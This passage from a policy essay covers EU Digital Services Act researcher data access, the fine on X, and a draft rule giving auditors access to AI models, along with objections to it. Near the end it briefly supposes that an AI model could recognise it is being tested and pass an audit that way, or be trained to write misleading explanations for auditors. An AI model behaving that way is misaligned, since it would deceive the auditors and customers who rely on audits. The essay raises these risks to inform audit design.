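Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as the recommendations a user received or a company's internal documents. Here a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, does the vetting. Most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so most of the work falls to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure:

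1. The researcher applies through an EU portal, showing an affiliation with a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, and the ability to keep the data secure. The data must be necessary and proportionate to the research, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells applicants to consider public data first.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides within about 80 working days. A researcher may apply through a regulator elsewhere, but that regulator only gives an opinion.
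3. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to seek a change. It may argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create serious vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. Mediation is also possible.
5. The researcher receives access on set terms. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, an Irish law firm's guide, warns that access can end at any time if monitoring shows a breach of those terms.

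The portal opened on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*).

Regulators had apparently still approved none of the applications by 16 September. Bruns (2026) recorded this in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, in notes on a lecture given that day by Katrin Weller of the German institute GESIS. Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google's AI-written search summaries, but AlgorithmWatch itself describes only making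 a request.

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a rejected request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on the day the portal opened and was rejected on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven points. The three applicants worked full time at Dutch universities, and two had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40. They still failed to prove that they were eligible researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority.

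The applicants accept much of the blame, since they applied before the regulators issued detailed guidance. They also defend strict safeguards for data this sensitive. They advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers and security staff from the start. A small non-profit that evaluates AI may have no such staff.

The Commission has been more effective at punishing obstruction. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. Two of the breaches were an inadequate advertising archive and misleading "verified" badges. The third was restricting researchers' access to data. X's terms barred researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping, according to Pingen (2025), *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. X's own access procedure was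 also full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

X then promised eligible researchers free access, faster decisions and an end to the contractual ban on scraping. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026, although a board of national regulators had judged it insufficient, mainly because of its weak audit measures (EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026)). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. Researchers will therefore learn whether X kept its promises about three years after the Commission began its investigation.

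X and its owner, Elon Musk, are asking an EU court to annul the decision. In September the US government applied to support them (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission said it was ready to defend its position (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). A European rule that compelled American AI developers to admit auditors could face similar opposition.

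Article 40 partly supports the idea that mandated access for critics can work. The Commission made a hostile company change its terms, at least on paper, and HHS has not yet publicly done the same with any information blocker. The route to deeper access remains unproven, but the platforms can't be blamed for that yet, because the applications were still with the regulators.

The Digital Services Act will soon apply to an AI company directly. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that it isn't settled how far the duties extend to ordinary chat. Under Article 40, researchers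 may be able to request logs or internal test results, but the article concerns data and doesn't clearly let anyone run an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

### A draft rule for AI

A legislature that wanted to compel access could start from the following clauses. The numbers in them are proposals for debate.

> **Covered developers.** This rule applies to every developer whose general-purpose models exceed the regulator's threshold for ability or use. It also covers models that the developer uses only internally.

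Unlike ONC's model card requirement, this clause would apply equally to competing developers, whether or not they sold to the government. The threshold would exempt small developers. Developers that publish their weights would have little extra to do, except for unreleased versions.

> The developer must provide an interface that lets approved auditors query a fixed, identified version of each covered model and keep full transcripts. The developer must also give customers complete logs of their own use. After a public trial, the regulator may also require the interface to provide functions such as access to token probabilities and original reasoning, and separate control of each safeguard.

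The clause follows the path that worked for FHIR, from a loose requirement to a common format and then a binding standard. Developers might never agree on the functions they would rather not offer, so the regulator needs the power to decide.

The EU recently used such a power on Google, which must share anonymised search data with rivals under another law, the Digital Markets Act. Almost nobody had bought the dataset Google offered, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*. The European Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 and in July adopted a decision that specified Google's duties down to individual data fields, as its *Alphabet specification proceedings* records. A regulator can evidently write a detailed specification in under six months once a general duty exists. It is too early to know whether rivals will find the data useful.

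> **Ban on obstruction.** The developer must not do anything it knows, or should know, is likely to prevent or discourage an approved audit. Examples of obstruction include low usage limits, account suspensions, retaliation and contract terms that let the developer veto findings.

The "should know" test comes from the information blocking rule for vendors, and it means the regulator does not have to prove what executives were thinking. The reference to contracts reflects one of the more encouraging results in health care, where fewer information exchanges now encounter restrictive contract language from vendors. A developer could still ask an auditor to remove a genuine secret from a report.

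> **Exceptions.** The developer may limit access only to address a specific security risk, to protect personal data, or because it lacks the technical means to provide access. It must give written reasons within ten business days, prove that the exception applies, and offer the closest safe alternative. An independent expert may examine confidential evidence.

The health record rules have ten exceptions, and vendors used the vaguest wording in them to refuse connections. The draft leaves out the exception for failing to agree on terms because it rewards a company for letting talks fail. The draft puts the burden of proof on the company refusing access, following the ruling against PointClickCare, which could not name a specific risk. It includes an expert because AI developers will often have a real risk to describe and good reason not to describe it in public. The duty to propose an alternative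 comes from Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act.

A public body accredits audit organisations after checking their competence, security, funding and ties to developers. Accredited organisations need only a short approval for each project. The developer may submit evidence about an applicant but does not take part in the decision.

GuardDog obtained medical records by giving a false purpose, so a stated purpose is not enough to justify access. Epic's dispute with Particle shows why a company shouldn't vet applicants it may compete with. Article 40 avoids both problems but requires researchers to prove everything again for each application and each platform. Under the draft, an organisation would prove its status and security once, and the public body would spot-check how the organisation used its access.

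> The regulator decides on each project within 20 business days, and the developer connects the auditor within 10 more. If the regulator misses its deadline, an accredited auditor receives black-box access automatically.

Eighty working days is about sixteen weeks, and a developer may have replaced the model by then. ONC's time limit for verifying app developers is a better guide because an inspector can easily tell whether a vendor has met it. The draft also puts pressure on the regulator, because Article 40 applications got stuck with regulators. Automatic approval covers only black-box access because mistakenly granting it would do less damage than mistakenly granting access to an unprotected model.

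> **Penalties.** From the day the duties apply, the regulator may fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and add daily penalties until access begins. It may also appoint an outside examiner at the developer's expense. If the regulator does not act within six months, the auditor may sue.

Fines for information blocking came late, and vendors can still dispute what counts as one violation. A maximum based on turnover avoids most of that dispute. At 3% of turnover, the maximum for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one act of information blocking. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

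Fines avoid harming the developer's customers. The examiner is modeled on the eClinicalWorks settlement. The right to sue would let auditors bring claims directly, without relying on state law as Real Time had to. But many auditors would lack the money or courage to sue, so the regulator would also have to test the interfaces itself.

### The case against a mandate

AI developers would object to the cost, and they would have some support from health care, where HHS expects large savings from trimming its certification rules. They would need staff to run the interface, protect it and answer auditors, often in the busy weeks before a launch.

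AISI's test runs against its hardest network typically cost a few hundred dollars each, but building the network took months. Much of the expense of good auditing therefore falls on the auditors, and the draft doesn't say who would pay them. Without money from governments or a levy on developers, few organisations could use their new right.

A premature standard could do more lasting damage. The EU wrote its logging duty before anyone had agreed what a useful AI log should contain, then had to postpone it. A trial period reduces this danger but can't remove it. If the regulator requires developers to hand over a model's original reasoning, and later models reason in a form that people can't read, developers might train those models to write an explanation for the auditor. The rule would then produce a lot of text that reveals little about how the model reached its decision.

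Regulation can also protect the companies it was meant to control, as HITECH's deadlines seem to have done for established record vendors. In AI, the duty would still indirectly affect the small developers that the threshold exempts. If large customers began to insist on audited models, a new company might wait months for an auditor who was busy with its bigger competitors. The regulator could help by letting smaller developers volunteer for audits and by publishing free test software, though the largest companies would still find compliance easiest.

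The most serious objection to auditor access is that it could create false assurance. Doctors trusted eClinicalWorks partly because it had a certificate. An AI model that recognises when it is being tested could pass an audit by an honest and competent auditor, and the developer could quote the result to customers. The draft therefore gives auditors access but awards no certificate. Auditors could also be required to publish which version they tested, for how long and with what access, though many readers would still look only for a pass. The objection is weaker as an argument for leaving things as they are, because developers already publish favourable results from tests that outsiders can't repeat.

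Some critics would prefer to give regulators the power to inspect a company or demand its documents when they have a reason. Such powers need no technical standard and can reach evidence that no interface would expose. Investigators learned from eClinicalWorks's own messages how the company had passed its test. The EU's AI Office already has powers of this kind over general-purpose models.

Britain has tested this approach on social media companies. In February 2026 its communications regulator, Ofcom, demanded detailed data on content moderation from Meta, TikTok and X, including how many users had seen harmful content. *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that X called the demand the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. All three companies went to court and lost in October (*Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge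 against British watchdog over online safety*, The Straits Times, 2026). Ofcom kept its power to demand the data, but the dispute lasted about eight months, and a regulator that wants to compare new AI models every few months can't repeat that dispute each time.

Inspection is better for finding out what a company has concealed, while a standing interface is better for repeating the same measurement across companies and versions. A government that could afford only one should probably start with inspection, because it can use it at once and aim it at the most worrying cases. But inspection depends on an agency that wants to use it, and the recent decline of the American centre for testing AI models shows how quickly that can change. Accredited auditors could carry on without such an agency if they had their own right of access and a court to enforce it.
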